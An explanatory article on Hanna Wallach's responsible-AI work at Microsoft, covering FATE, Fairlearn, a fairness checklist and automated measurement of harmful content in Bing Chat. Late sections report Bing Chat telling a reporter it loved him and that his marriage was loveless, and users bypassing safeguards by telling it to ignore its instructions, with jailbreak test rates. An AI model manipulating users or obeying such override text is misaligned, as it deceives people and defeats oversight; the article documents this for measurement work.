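# Hanna Wallach's work at Microsoft on AI fairness and responsible AI measurement

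## Wallach's roles at Microsoft and the origins of the FATE group

Hanna Wallach is a machine learning researcher at Microsoft Research in New York City. She spent the first part of her career using machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from data, to study society. Since the mid-2010s she has worked mainly on how AI systems treat people unfairly or otherwise harm them, and on how a company can measure those harms. Microsoft calls this field responsible AI. Microsoft Research's biography lists her as vice president and distinguished scientist in FATE, its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. She also leads the Sociotechnical Alignment Center (STAC), a small applied science team.

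Her work at Microsoft ranges from research related to the Fairlearn software toolkit and a fairness checklist for developers to measuring harmful content in the chatbot Bing Chat and developing a framework for evaluating generative AI. She did nearly all of it with colleagues. Most of the public record of who did what comes from Microsoft's own pages and podcasts, which are decent evidence for dates and titles but weaker evidence for influence.

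### From topic models to fairness

Wallach studied computer science at Cambridge, took a master's degree at Edinburgh and returned to Cambridge for a PhD with David MacKay on the statistical analysis of text. On a Microsoft Research podcast (2025), she recalled trying to combine n-gram models with topic models. N-gram models predict a word from the few words before it. Topic models treat each document as a mixture of themes, and each theme as a set of words that tend to occur together. They infer the themes from the text. Statisticians call such a theme a latent variable, meaning a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to estimate from something else.

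During her PhD, Wallach realized that text interested her mostly because people write it to communicate with one another. That led her to computational social science, a field then taking shape, in which researchers use statistical and machine learning methods on digital records to answer social scientists' questions. The University of Massachusetts Amherst hired her in 2010 as one of four founding members of its program in the field. She worked mostly with political scientists, often on government transparency, and the data she analyzed included email networks, press releases and meeting transcripts.

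Wallach expected to love her faculty job but did not. She said in 2025 that, of the companies that made her offers, only Microsoft Research wanted her to continue the research she was already doing. She has also said that her first year there ended with the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, held at the 2014 NIPS conference (the field's main annual meeting, now called NeurIPS). That puts her arrival around the start of 2014.

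Wallach was an invited speaker at the workshop. Her talk, "Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences," had four parts: data, questions, models and findings. *Addressing Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, a short Microsoft Research post about the talk, quotes her urging computer scientists to look inside their big data sets for the smaller ones "nested within these larger collections," where the average pattern may not hold. For example, suppose 95 of every 100 records come from one group of people. A model that gets all 95 right and the other five wrong is 95% accurate, but a developer who checks only the overall figure won't see that it fails everyone in the smaller group.

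After the workshop she planned to give fairness about a day a week. It took over. In an interview from around the start of 2019, TWIML's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, she placed the turn about four years earlier, which fits the date of the talk, and described it as a natural step. Her research was already about people, and outside research she had co-founded the Women in Machine Learning workshop and two projects to bring women into open-source software. (Microsoft sponsored the interview series, so this too is a friendly source.)

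Wallach's examples reflect what she carried over from the social sciences. Some school systems have judged teachers by their students' test scores, assuming that scores track the quality of teaching. A predictive policing system may treat past arrests as a record of past crime, although arrests also depend on where the police choose to patrol. In both cases, a number is a poor proxy for something that nobody can observe directly. Wallach concluded that unfairness comes from decisions people make at every stage, starting with the choice of what to build, and not just from the algorithm or the data. She said the right decision is sometimes not to build the system at all.

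Wallach took a similar approach to interpretability, which she began studying around 2016 with her Microsoft colleague Jenn Wortman Vaughan. Other researchers were publishing models they described as interpretable without saying to whom or for what purpose. Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and three colleagues treated interpretability as another latent property and ran controlled experiments with people to see what affected it. They found that intuitions about what makes a model easy to understand were often wrong.

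### Who founded FATE, and when

Wallach co-founded FATE with Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, and Fernando Diaz, a computer scientist who works on search and recommendation systems. Crawford said so on a Microsoft Research podcast in February 2018. That June, when Diaz rejoined the company in Montreal after working at Spotify, Microsoft Research also credited the three with founding the group in New York.

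Other accounts are less complete. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Kate Crawford*, and Metter's *Q&A with Microsoft Research's Kate Crawford on Her New Book* (2021) call Crawford a co-founder without mentioning the others. Microsoft's staff profile, *Sarah Bird*, describes Bird, now the company's chief product officer for responsible AI, as "one of the founding researchers," which could mean either a founder or an early member. Wallach's own Microsoft biography lists the workshop and the open-source projects she co-founded but places her in FATE without calling her a founder. None of these accounts contradicts Crawford's, which is first-hand and which her employer repeated within months.

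The date the group started is less certain. In February 2018 Crawford described it as "coming into its third year" and, a few minutes later, as three years old. Taken literally, these descriptions mean it started in early 2016 and early 2015, respectively. Diaz, on another podcast from Microsoft Research (2018), said only that they had started it "a few years ago." Microsoft created the group's web page in March 2017, according to the data record for Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017).

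By October 2016, the people around FATE were publishing together. *Solon Barocas*, a page on the work of an affiliate of the New York research institute Data & Society, lists a paper from that month by Bird, Barocas, Crawford, Diaz and Wallach on autonomous experimentation, in which a system automatically runs experiments on its users in real time. Crawford's example was a traffic app. If the app sent every driver down the same road, the road would jam, so it spreads drivers across several routes, some of them slower. A commuter on a slower route loses a few minutes, but a parent driving a sick child to the hospital would want to refuse that route and has no way to tell the app. Similarly, a health app may push a user to exercise more when it has no record of the user's heart condition. The researchers wanted to know what consent could mean for people who do not realize they are in an experiment.

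Crawford put FATE at four people in early 2018, and said that product teams were already coming to her and Wallach with questions about training data or about outputs that might discriminate. Diaz later built a sibling group in Montreal. As of May 2026, the New York group's page named no leader and listed eight people, including Wallach, Crawford, Barocas, Wortman Vaughan and Miro Dudík, a machine learning researcher who worked with Wallach on fairness tools.

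### Three kinds of harm

Wallach has long used vocabulary that came from one of the group's early projects. With Barocas, Crawford and Aaron Shapiro, then at the University of Pennsylvania, she surveyed how computer scientists had written about bias. They found that most of the literature dealt with systems that deny someone a job, bail or credit. Much less of it dealt with systems that demean a group of people without denying anyone anything. Crawford presented the results in a keynote at NIPS in 2017, to an audience of about 8,000.

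Wallach's TWIML interview has a fuller version, with three main kinds of harm:

- An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities, resources or information. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring tool over fears that it would reinforce the shortage of women in technical jobs.
- A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups than for others, even if nothing is being handed out. The researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial software for classifying people's gender from photographs was less accurate for some groups.
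- A representational harm lies in how a system depicts a group, for instance by stereotyping or demeaning it. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that web searches for names that sounded Black were more likely to bring up advertisements that played on stereotypes of Black criminality.

An investigator can look for an allocation harm by comparing a system's decisions across groups, and for a quality-of-service harm by comparing its error rates. Wallach prefers to call these numbers parity metrics rather than fairness metrics, because fairness also includes justice and due process, which they don't measure. Representational harms are harder to measure, because an investigator can count stereotyping advertisements only after deciding which wording carries the stereotype, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

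### From research group to company policy

Until 2018 Wallach was, by her own account, entirely a researcher and had little involvement in the rest of the company. Early that year she became co-chair of an internal working group on fairness, part of Microsoft's advisory committee on AI ethics, Aether. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, and Brad Smith, the company's president, had founded Aether in 2016. The committee does much of its work through such groups, each with expert co-chairs, and Wortman Vaughan led the equivalent work on transparency and interpretability. Wallach has called the appointment a big transition in her career because it brought her into regular contact with engineers and policy staff. As she put it, none of them had settled ways of doing this work at the time, and research could shape what the company did.

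Her titles rose over the same period. She was a principal researcher at the time of the TWIML interview and a senior principal researcher in 2020, when Microsoft Research's *Fairness and interpretability in AI* still described her as co-chair of the fairness group. By 2021 she was a senior principal research manager, according to SciPy's conference page *Hanna Wallach*. Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* introduced her as a partner research manager in September 2023, and she said there that she managed a number of researchers and also did her own research. By December 2025 she was a vice president and distinguished scientist. She appears to have kept that position in 2026, since the staff list for Microsoft Research's *FATE* gave the same title in February. Microsoft Research also names her as one of four leads on a 2026 fellowship project that applies psychometrics, the science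 of measuring mental traits, to the evaluation of generative AI.

She founded STAC in 2022. In its name, "sociotechnical" describes problems that depend on people and institutions as much as on code, and "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC*, the team concentrates on measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems. Its researchers, applied scientists and linguists draw on measurement theory from the social sciences and on speech act theory, the study of what people do with words, such as threatening or promising. FATE publishes research on the social effects of AI across a wide range of disciplines. STAC works with FATE but has a narrower role, turning research into methods that product teams can use, often during development.

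Neither group has any documented power to stop a product. That authority belongs to the Office of Responsible AI, a policy and governance team that Aether helped set up in 2019 under Natasha Crampton, previously Aether's chief counsel. According to *Aether Committee*, an account on Horvitz's website, the Office oversees the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that teams must follow when they build and release AI systems. The Office's staff wrote the Standard with help from Aether's experts, and Wallach and other researchers contributed. The Office also runs the Sensitive Uses review, which Aether started. A project goes to review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of seriously injuring someone, damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities (such as access to credit or a job), or restricting human rights. The review committee can then set conditions or hold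 the project back. Microsoft has turned down or limited some customer deals as a result, according to the same account, which does not give a number.

Since handing over those functions, Aether has gone back to giving advice. It organizes studies of new technology for senior leaders and product teams, and it examined GPT-4 and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot months before their general release. Sarah Bird's team does most of the engineering work on responsible AI. In 2023, Wallach held that a product's developers have to decide for themselves what it may and may not say, and write that down as policy. Her teams can tell them how often the system breaks the policy and whether a fix has worked.

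## Fairlearn and the AI fairness checklist

In 2018, the year Wallach became co-chair of Aether's fairness group, she and four other researchers published a way to train a model under a fairness rule. Their paper, *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer et al., 2018), deals with binary classification, in which a model makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay. The algorithm became the starting point for Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft launched the same year. Wallach's four co-authors had presented a preliminary version without her at a 2017 workshop, so the basic idea probably predates her involvement.

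### Two definitions of fairness

In their setup, each training example has features X (such as income and payment history), a protected attribute A (such as race or sex) and a true outcome Y. A classifier h turns the features into a prediction of 0 or 1. Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors. Agarwal and colleagues wanted the one that makes the fewest errors while also meeting a parity condition, and they concentrated on two such conditions:

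- Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group: P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) = P(h(X) = 1) for every group a.
- Equalized odds requires the same selection rate among people with the same true outcome: P(h(X) = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(h(X) = 1 | Y = y) for every group a and outcome y.

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. A lender receives 100 applications from city residents and 100 from rural residents, and its model approves some of each.

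| | City | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approvals among them | 48 (80%) | 28 (70%) |
| Applicants who would default | 40 | 60 |
| Approvals among them | 12 (30%) | 12 (20%) |
| Overall selection rate | 60% | 40% |

The selection rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the model fails demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds, by 10 points among the applicants who would repay and 10 among those who would default. A perfect model, which approves exactly the applicants who would repay, would eliminate the equalized odds gaps, but its selection rates would still be 60% and 40%. Demographic parity therefore rules out a perfect model whenever outcomes differ between groups. It would also allow a lender to assess city applicants carefully and pick rural applicants at random, as long as it approved the same share of each.

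Equalized odds avoids both problems, but it relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. A model trained on arrest records, as in Wallach's policing example, could satisfy equalized odds perfectly and still reproduce the pattern of police patrols.

### How the algorithm works

Agarwal and colleagues wrote both definitions in one general form and posed the problem as minimizing err(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c. The term err(h) is the error rate, and μ(h) is a list of average predictions, one for each group and one for everybody. The matrix M computes the differences between these averages, and c sets how large a difference is acceptable. Setting c to zero requires exact parity. Many other definitions also fit this form.

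The next step is to turn the constraints into costs. The researchers added a penalty λ for each violated constraint to the error rate, which gives L = err + λ·(Mμ − c). They then treated the problem as a game. One player chooses classifiers to make L small, and the other chooses penalties to make it large. At the equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing course, the first player has the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints, up to a small error. The algorithm approaches that point in rounds:

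1. It starts with penalties that cancel out, so the first round trains an ordinary model.
2. It measures how far that model violates each constraint and raises the penalties on the violations.
3. It converts the penalties into a cost for each possible prediction on each training example. The difference between the two costs becomes the example's weight, and the cheaper prediction becomes its label.
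4. It trains an ordinary classifier on the reweighted data, then goes back to step 2.
5. It stops when neither player could gain more than a preset amount by switching.

In the lender example, with demographic parity as the goal, the penalties might after a few rounds add 0.2 to the loss for approving any city applicant and subtract 0.2 from the loss for approving any rural one. Before this adjustment, a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. For a city applicant who repaid, rejection still has a loss of 1 but approval now has a loss of 0.2, so the example's weight is the difference, 0.8. A rural applicant who repaid gets a weight of 1.2. Among applicants who defaulted, the weights are 1.2 for city and 0.8 for rural. Training the next model therefore puts more emphasis on approving rural applicants who repaid and rejecting city applicants who defaulted. If the adjustment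 grows past 1, some labels flip, and the algorithm trains the model to reject certain city applicants who repaid.

The resulting classifier is a random mixture of the models from all the rounds. For each new applicant, it picks one at random and uses its prediction. Mixing allows a better trade-off between accuracy and parity than any single model could, but it can also give two identical applicants different predictions. For users who want a single fixed model, the researchers offered a simpler version, grid search, which tries a range of penalties and keeps the model with the best trade-off. Grid search is practical only with very few groups.

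Agarwal and colleagues tested the main algorithm on four data sets of 7,918 to 60,420 records each, predicting income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and holding a prestigious job. They compared it with three older methods: reweighting the data once, relabeling borderline examples, and setting a separate threshold for each group after training. Their method generally matched or beat the others. Nearly all the methods cut the disparities substantially with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger on the Dutch census data used for the job task. Separate thresholds closed the gaps but sometimes produced more errors.

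Unlike separate thresholds, the algorithm can make predictions without data on a person's race or sex. That comparison didn't test this advantage, because the researchers gave every method the same data to keep it even. The algorithm does need data on race or sex during training, and many companies turned out not to have it.

### What industry teams needed

Wallach and Dudík also worked on a study of what would help practitioners, led by Kenneth Holstein, then at Carnegie Mellon University. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the researchers interviewed 35 people on 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the same problems were. In the main round of interviews, they asked people to recall a fairness problem and imagine they had a magical oracle that could answer any question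 about it. This let people describe what they needed without limiting themselves to tools they thought possible.

Academic research on fairness had mostly taken the training data as given and tried to fix the model, but most interviewees said their teams saw data collection as the most important place to intervene. Published methods usually required each individual's demographic details, while teams often had demographic data only at a coarser level, if at all. Researchers had also concentrated on problems like hiring and predicting reoffending, where a metric can capture at least part of what fairness means. Teams building chatbots, search engines and tutoring software wanted ways to examine a whole system in use. They also struggled to anticipate which groups might be harmed.

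The researchers found participants through their contacts and press coverage rather than at random, and many of the people they approached declined because they feared leaks or distrusted researchers. Teams that had never thought about fairness were probably underrepresented, so fairness practices in general may have been worse than those in the sample.

### From algorithm to toolkit

According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, Dudík started the project in 2018 as a software package to accompany the reductions paper. He, Wallach and others then tried to adapt it for industry and ran into much the same mismatch. Relatively few teams needed to fix a yes-or-no classifier. Many were ranking things or predicting quantities, and teams commonly needed help finding out whether they had a fairness problem at all. Assessment therefore became a central part of the toolkit.

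Engineers from Microsoft's cloud machine learning service worked with researchers to greatly expand the project in the second half of 2019. According to Microsoft, Sarah Bird led the product development. Microsoft's white paper *Fairlearn* (2020) lists Bird, Dudík, Wallach and Kathleen Walker, of a design firm, as its writers and Dudík as the technical lead. In *Fairlearn* (2023), Weerts, Dudík and colleagues thank Wallach, Bird and four others for "critical contributions" to the initial project. None of these accounts specifies what Wallach did, but her documented work was in the research, the writing and the effort to fit the tool to industry.

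To assess a model, a user supplies its predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group. Fairlearn calculates a measure such as the error rate or selection rate for each group, then reports the differences or ratios between groups, which are called parity metrics. For the invented lender, the selection rates would be 60% and 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 0.67. That ratio is below the four-fifths threshold that US employment guidelines use as a rule of thumb in hiring. However, Weerts and colleagues avoid legal terms in the toolkit's documentation because fairness in their sense is distinct from compliance with discrimination law.

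Fairlearn can also try to reduce a gap at three points. Before training, it can remove correlations between the features and the sensitive attribute. During training, it can apply the reductions algorithm, or train a second network to infer people's group from the model's predictions and adjust the model until the second network no longer can. After training, it can set a separate threshold for each group.

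All of this addresses allocation harms and quality-of-service harms. As Microsoft acknowledged in 2020, the toolkit can't deal with representational harms except indirectly.

Fairlearn moved to independent governance in 2021. Its nine listed maintainers now include Dudík and Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, but not Wallach. The project is still active, with a new version released on June 7, 2026, according to the *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an index of Python packages.

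### A trial on loan applications

The most detailed demonstration came from Microsoft and the accounting firm EY. In *Assessing and mitigating unfairness in credit models with the Fairlearn toolkit* (2020), Dudík, Chen and nine colleagues, including Wallach, used more than 300,000 loan applications, of which 8% had ended in default. They trained a standard model to predict default without using applicants' sex as an input, and found that its errors still differed between men and women. They then tried to reduce the gap with separate thresholds and grid search. For each sex, the table shows what share of the applicants who would repay were rejected (false rejections) and what share of those who would default were approved (missed defaults).

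| Model | False rejections, women | False rejections, men | Missed defaults, women | Missed defaults, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 35% | 37% | 31% |
| Separate thresholds | 31% | 31% | 34% | 35% |
| Grid search | 32% | 33% | 32% | 33% |

Both methods cut the largest gap from 8 percentage points to 1, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The weighted error rate, which averages the two kinds of error, stayed at about 32%. It gives missed defaults extra weight because the researchers assumed that a missed default costs the lender 11.5 times as much as a false rejection. Without Fairlearn, halving the gap by moving the original model's single threshold would have raised the weighted error rate to 40%.

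With grid search, the false rejection rate fell by 2 points among men and rose by 5 among women, a difference the average doesn't show. More creditworthy women would be denied loans so that the two groups' rates could match, but fewer women would receive loans they couldn't repay, which can also do lasting damage. A parity metric can't determine whether this tradeoff is fair. Dudík and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed each kind of error does the same harm to both groups, and that a fuller analysis would not make that assumption.

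The law also limits these methods. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from using sex to set separate thresholds. Grid search doesn't need the applicant's sex when the lender makes a decision, but the researchers warned that using that information in training might also cause legal trouble. They ran the whole exercise on a data set, so it is evidence that the methods work technically, but not that a lender adopted them.

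### A checklist without a pass mark

When Wallach took over Aether's fairness group, people kept asking why she didn't build a tool that would automatically make a system fair. She told them that no single tool could do it. According to Microsoft Research, she then heard a podcast episode about checklists and concluded that people in the technology industry were asking for software when they wanted a framework.

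Other organizations had already published AI ethics checklists, mostly with little input from the people who would use them. In aviation, where airplane manufacturers often wrote the checklists and airlines seldom adapted them, pilots skipped or bundled items that seemed redundant, sometimes with catastrophic results. To avoid similar problems, Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed their AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, as they describe in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). Michael Madaio was a doctoral student interning at Microsoft, and Wallach was one of his three co-authors.

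The researchers began with 14 interviews, while two of them and others at Microsoft drafted a first version of the checklist. In 27 workshops over two rounds, practitioners marked the draft with sticky notes and used colored dots to show which items would be easy or hard for their teams. The researchers revised the draft after each round. In the second round, they also showed participants storyboards of how a checklist might succeed or fail in a company.

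The finished document, Madaio's *AI Fairness Checklist*, follows a product through six stages:

- Envision: the team describes the system's purpose, who might benefit or suffer, and whether it should exist at all.
- Define: it specifies the design and data and chooses its own fairness criteria.
- Prototype: it documents an early version and tests it with different groups of people.
- Build: it repeats those checks on the production system.
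- Launch: it sets up ways to receive complaints and to withdraw the system if necessary.
- Evolve: it watches for new harms and for changes in how people use the system.

Each stage comes with suggestions for when to do the work, such as during design reviews or meetings where a team decides whether to go ahead. If a team can't fix a potential harm, it should record why and consider stopping.

The checklist contains no numerical thresholds. Teams decide how much deviation from their criteria is acceptable. Participants had warned that a fixed target would be easy to game, and that managers whose rewards depend on looking responsible would have a reason to game it. One compared the idea to security checklists, which had led people to think that ticking every box made them safe. The researchers instead followed the example of checklists in structural engineering, which make sure that the right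 people have met and talked about risks that nobody can list in advance.

### Does it become box-ticking anyway?

Critics of toolkits and checklists argue that both reduce moral and political questions to technical tasks. Wallach and her co-authors largely share this concern. Madaio and colleagues wrote that toolkits often rely on simplified, quantitative definitions of complex concepts, and that purely technical fixes can become "ethics washing," a show of concern without action. Wallach told Microsoft Research that she couldn't say who a particular system might harm, but that a team that had never discussed the question was "definitely doing it wrong." The tools were meant to start that discussion, and the checklist states that completing it will not guarantee fairness.

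Participants in the checklist study said a few committed people did fairness work on their own, often at some risk to their careers. Many thought a checklist would help only if senior managers made fairness a priority. The researchers planned to test their checklist in pilot studies with teams. Microsoft's project page, *AI Fairness Checklist*, lists supporting adoption as an aim, but reports only the design work and gives no figures on use.

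A later study provides better evidence, although it tested neither the checklist nor Fairlearn. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues, again including Wallach, led 33 practitioners on ten teams at three companies through planning the sort of group-by-group comparison that Fairlearn calculates. Seven teams completed the exercise, which had two workshops held two to six weeks apart. The researchers encouraged the teams to continue planning between the workshops, but none had discussed it by the time they came back.

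The teams had trouble with every decision they had to make before the calculation. Most lacked a standard measure of good performance. On a fraud detection project, a dispute over how strict the model should be nearly became "a literal fight," and the team gave in to the commercial side. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no part in the discussion. Few teams had ways to consult the people most likely to be harmed, so members relied on their own experience. Privacy rules kept the teams from collecting demographic data, and several considered using data from colleagues, who were unlikely to resemble their users.

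Teams also could not examine every group, and how they chose tended to favor people who were already well served. Some started with groups they had data on, or with problems that were easy to fix. One participant mentioned speakers of British English, whom AI systems rarely neglect. Others considered which failures might go viral or which markets mattered most to the business. A team could choose in any of these ways even after a thorough and sincere discussion, so discussion alone is a weak safeguard.

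Some participants wanted more direction than the checklist gives. One asked for a company-wide list of groups, with a rule that any team that had not at least considered them was "missing a requirement." Such a rule would encourage some of the box-ticking that the checklist's designers wanted to avoid, but it would also give an employee who raised the issue a requirement to cite instead of a list of discussion topics.

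## Measuring harmful content in Bing Chat and later products

Fairlearn offers little help with a chatbot that might insult or stereotype people. Microsoft faced that problem in 2022, when it began building GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, into its search engine, Bing. The product became Bing Chat, and Wallach led the research on measuring its harmful content.

### An early look at GPT-4

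Wallach described the work on a Microsoft Research podcast in September 2023. She heard about GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, just before a couple of weeks out of the office. While she was away, Aether organized a quick evaluation of an early version, intended as a starting point rather than a full assessment. The evaluators found the model much more fluent than its predecessor, GPT-3, and better at reasoning. They also found that GPT-3's known risks remained and that some might have grown. GPT-4 could still stereotype people and make things up, and its writing could be highly persuasive. Wallach worried most about text that demeaned people in subtle and persuasive ways. The evaluators also found that GPT-4 showed some promise at recognizing harmful content, which later proved useful.

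A couple of months later, Wallach learned that Microsoft was putting GPT-4 into Bing, and the company asked her to be the research lead for its work on harmful content. She recalled feeling "anxious but excited." Her applied science team had spent the previous eight months building a framework for measuring fairness-related harms, and had refined it on several Microsoft products. The framework now had to cover free-form text on any subject, conversations that could change direction, and harmful content other than unfairness, such as violence.

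Microsoft's staff page *Chad Atalla* gives a different origin. It credits Atalla, an applied scientist, with building the first version of the framework that Microsoft used for the initial Bing Chat release, while running a small responsible AI team elsewhere in the company and before joining STAC. Wallach credited her team's eight months of work and named no individual, while Atalla's page mentions no earlier work by her team. Both accounts could be true. Her team may have built on Atalla's version, or the two accounts may use "framework" for different things, such as the software and the definitions of harm. Neither account includes enough dates to settle it.

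### Why red teaming isn't enough

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard has three stages: identify, measure and mitigate. Identifying harms means finding individual examples of them, often through red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company red-teamed the bare model with OpenAI from late summer 2022, then ran many rounds of red teaming on Bing's new features before the public preview.

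Red teaming can't show how common a harm is. Suppose testers spend a week on a chatbot and collect 40 hateful replies. That proves the chatbot can produce them, but the testers were trying to provoke such replies and kept using whatever worked, so the flaw might affect one ordinary conversation in ten or one in a million. If they find only 20 after a fix, the fix may have worked, or they may have tried different attacks. To find out, someone has to run the same set of conversations before and after the fix and count the failures. Microsoft did this in the measurement stage, which it repeated whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

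Wallach's team first looked for existing tests. Many public data sets measured "bias" or "toxicity" without defining either clearly, and they grouped different problems together. They also didn't account for context. For example, a chatbot may summarize a violent film but shouldn't threaten its user. A user may talk about being stereotyped, but the chatbot shouldn't pretend to have had the same experience. The team started from scratch after finding that adapting these data sets was often no easier.

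### Inputs, conversations and scores

The team began with taxonomies of harm, based on social science and linguistics, that divide a broad idea such as unfairness into specific types. It then wrote templates with blanks and filled the blanks from word lists. In Wallach's example, a user asks how to convince a relative that dating a certain kind of person is a bad idea, with blanks for the kind of person and the objection. Changing the kind of person can turn a question about ethnicity into one about sexuality, and changing the objection from a moral condemnation to a false generalization changes the harm from stigmatizing to stereotyping. With 20 templates, 30 groups and 10 objections, a team would have 6,000 questions and would know the harm and group each one was meant to test.

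The second step was to generate conversations. A chatbot's reply depends on what came before it, so single questions weren't enough. Experts wrote templates for the kinds of conversation that might lead to harmful content, and another AI system played the user and chatted with Bing.

In the third step, human experts scored the conversations using written guidelines based on the same taxonomies. To repeat the measurements at scale, the team adapted the guidelines for GPT-4, compared its labels with the experts', and revised the guidelines until the two agreed well enough. Wallach called the final agreement "acceptable," and Microsoft called it "significant," but neither gave a figure. Because the product being measured also ran on GPT-4, GPT-4 could easily have missed the harms it tended to produce.

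### The published numbers

*A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller description in October 2023. Its 17 authors include Wallach, Atalla and Sarah Bird. It doesn't mention Bing, but its method closely matches Microsoft's account of the Bing work, and one of its sample templates sets up a web search conversation with a chatbot.

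The method uses one language model to play the user, a second as the system under test and a third to score the results. The simulated user gets a short description of a person and a goal, with blanks for details such as the topic. The scoring model gets a definition of the harm, some examples and a rule for what counts as a defect. On a ten-point scale of violent content, for instance, a product team might count any score of 7 or more. The main result is the defect rate:

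defect rate = conversations that count as defects ÷ all conversations tested

Magooda and colleagues used GPT-4 as both the simulated user and the scorer, and tested three models that they did not name.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.37% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Violent content | 17.7% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| Hateful or unfair content | 14.9% | 14.4% | 13.2% |
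| Reproducing songs | 45.8% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Reproducing books | 2.75% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Reproducing news | 9.6% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Jailbreak: adult content | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Jailbreak: illegal persuasion | 4.1% | 4% | 4% |
| Jailbreak: revealing its instructions | 79.4% | 51.5% | 53% |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a system's safeguards. These rates are useful only for comparing systems on the same tests. The templates are designed to draw out harmful content, so a rate of 17% doesn't mean that 17% of ordinary conversations turn violent. A rate of zero would mean only that the system passed every test in the set. The researchers also didn't report how many conversations they ran, so the small differences in hateful content could be noise. They favored Models 2 and 3 partly because these reproduced less protected material, but the two models did so for songs and news,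 not for books.

The researchers published figures for agreement between people and GPT-4 on only one measure, groundedness, which is whether an answer sticks to the documents supplied with the question. On 266 examples, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 gave the same score as the human raters 60% of the time, was within one point 80.5% of the time, and was within two points 93.6% of the time. Two raters picking scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time and within two points 76% of the time, so the last two figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers had not yet measured how often people agreed with one another. They gave no agreement figures for hateful, violent or sexual content, so readers can't tell from the paper how well the automated scoring worked for the harms that Wallach's workstream covered.

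Magooda and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. The scoring model sometimes justified a score by citing text that wasn't there, and it could score the same conversation differently on a second try. They reduced the variation by scoring each conversation several times, such as five or seven, and taking the most common result, although this can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Simulated users may also not write the way some groups of people do, and so miss harms that affect those groups. The researchers advised treating the amount of harmful content found as a lower bound. This is a sensible precaution, but the true amount could be lower, because the scoring model could also flag harmless text.

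### Long conversations after the launch

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users in February 2023, and disturbing conversations soon became public. *Bing Unbound*, a news roundup on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes one in which a New York Times reporter asked the chatbot about its inner desires. It declared its love for him and insisted that he and his spouse did not love each other.

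About a week after the launch, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce repetitive replies or an unintended tone. It suggested that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It soon raised the limits to six and 60. By Microsoft's count, about 1% of conversations had reached 50 messages.

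Microsoft was measuring harms before the launch. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, told Chambers, a journalist at *Technology Record*, that by November the company had worked out how to measure problems such as made-up facts. The simulated conversations had several turns, but Wallach's interview, Microsoft's description of its Bing measurements, and the paper by Magooda and colleagues don't give their length, so these documents do not show whether the tests covered conversations of 15 questions or more. Microsoft wrote that it learned about the problem during the preview, which suggests that the tests either stopped too early or did not detect it.

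Longer tests might not have been enough, because a declaration of love isn't obviously hateful, sexual or violent, and a scorer following guidelines for those harms could have let it pass. Tests based on templates can also easily miss unexpected uses. Microsoft said that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, a use it "didn't fully envision."

Limiting the length of conversations was a simple mitigation. Wallach said that for years the main mitigation had been filtering, or removing or blocking material in the training data, the user's messages or the system's replies. She found it odd that companies used filters so widely but said so little about them, and she had begun research on how practitioners build and evaluate them. Newer methods include adding instructions to each user's message, although early Bing users could get around these by telling the chatbot to ignore them.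 Developers can also train a model further on people's preferences, or remind users that its answers may be wrong. Most products combine several methods in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

If all of that is not enough, Wallach said, a company can delay a product or decide not to release it. Microsoft's description of the Bing measurements includes no defect rates and no threshold for stopping the launch, so outsiders can't tell how close the company came to delaying or canceling it.

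### From Bing to Microsoft's customers

In March 2024 Microsoft began offering customers a version of the method as safety evaluations in Azure AI Studio, its platform for building AI applications. Minsoo (2024) wrote in *Introducing AI-assisted Risk and Safety evaluations in Azure AI Foundry* that the tool drew on Microsoft Research work that had supported the launch of the company's own Copilot assistants. Microsoft's *Public Preview* announcement credits Microsoft Research with the prompt templates. In September 2024, Ray wrote in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track* that Wallach's team was one of the tool's developers. All three sources are Microsoft publications, and they agree on where the method came from.

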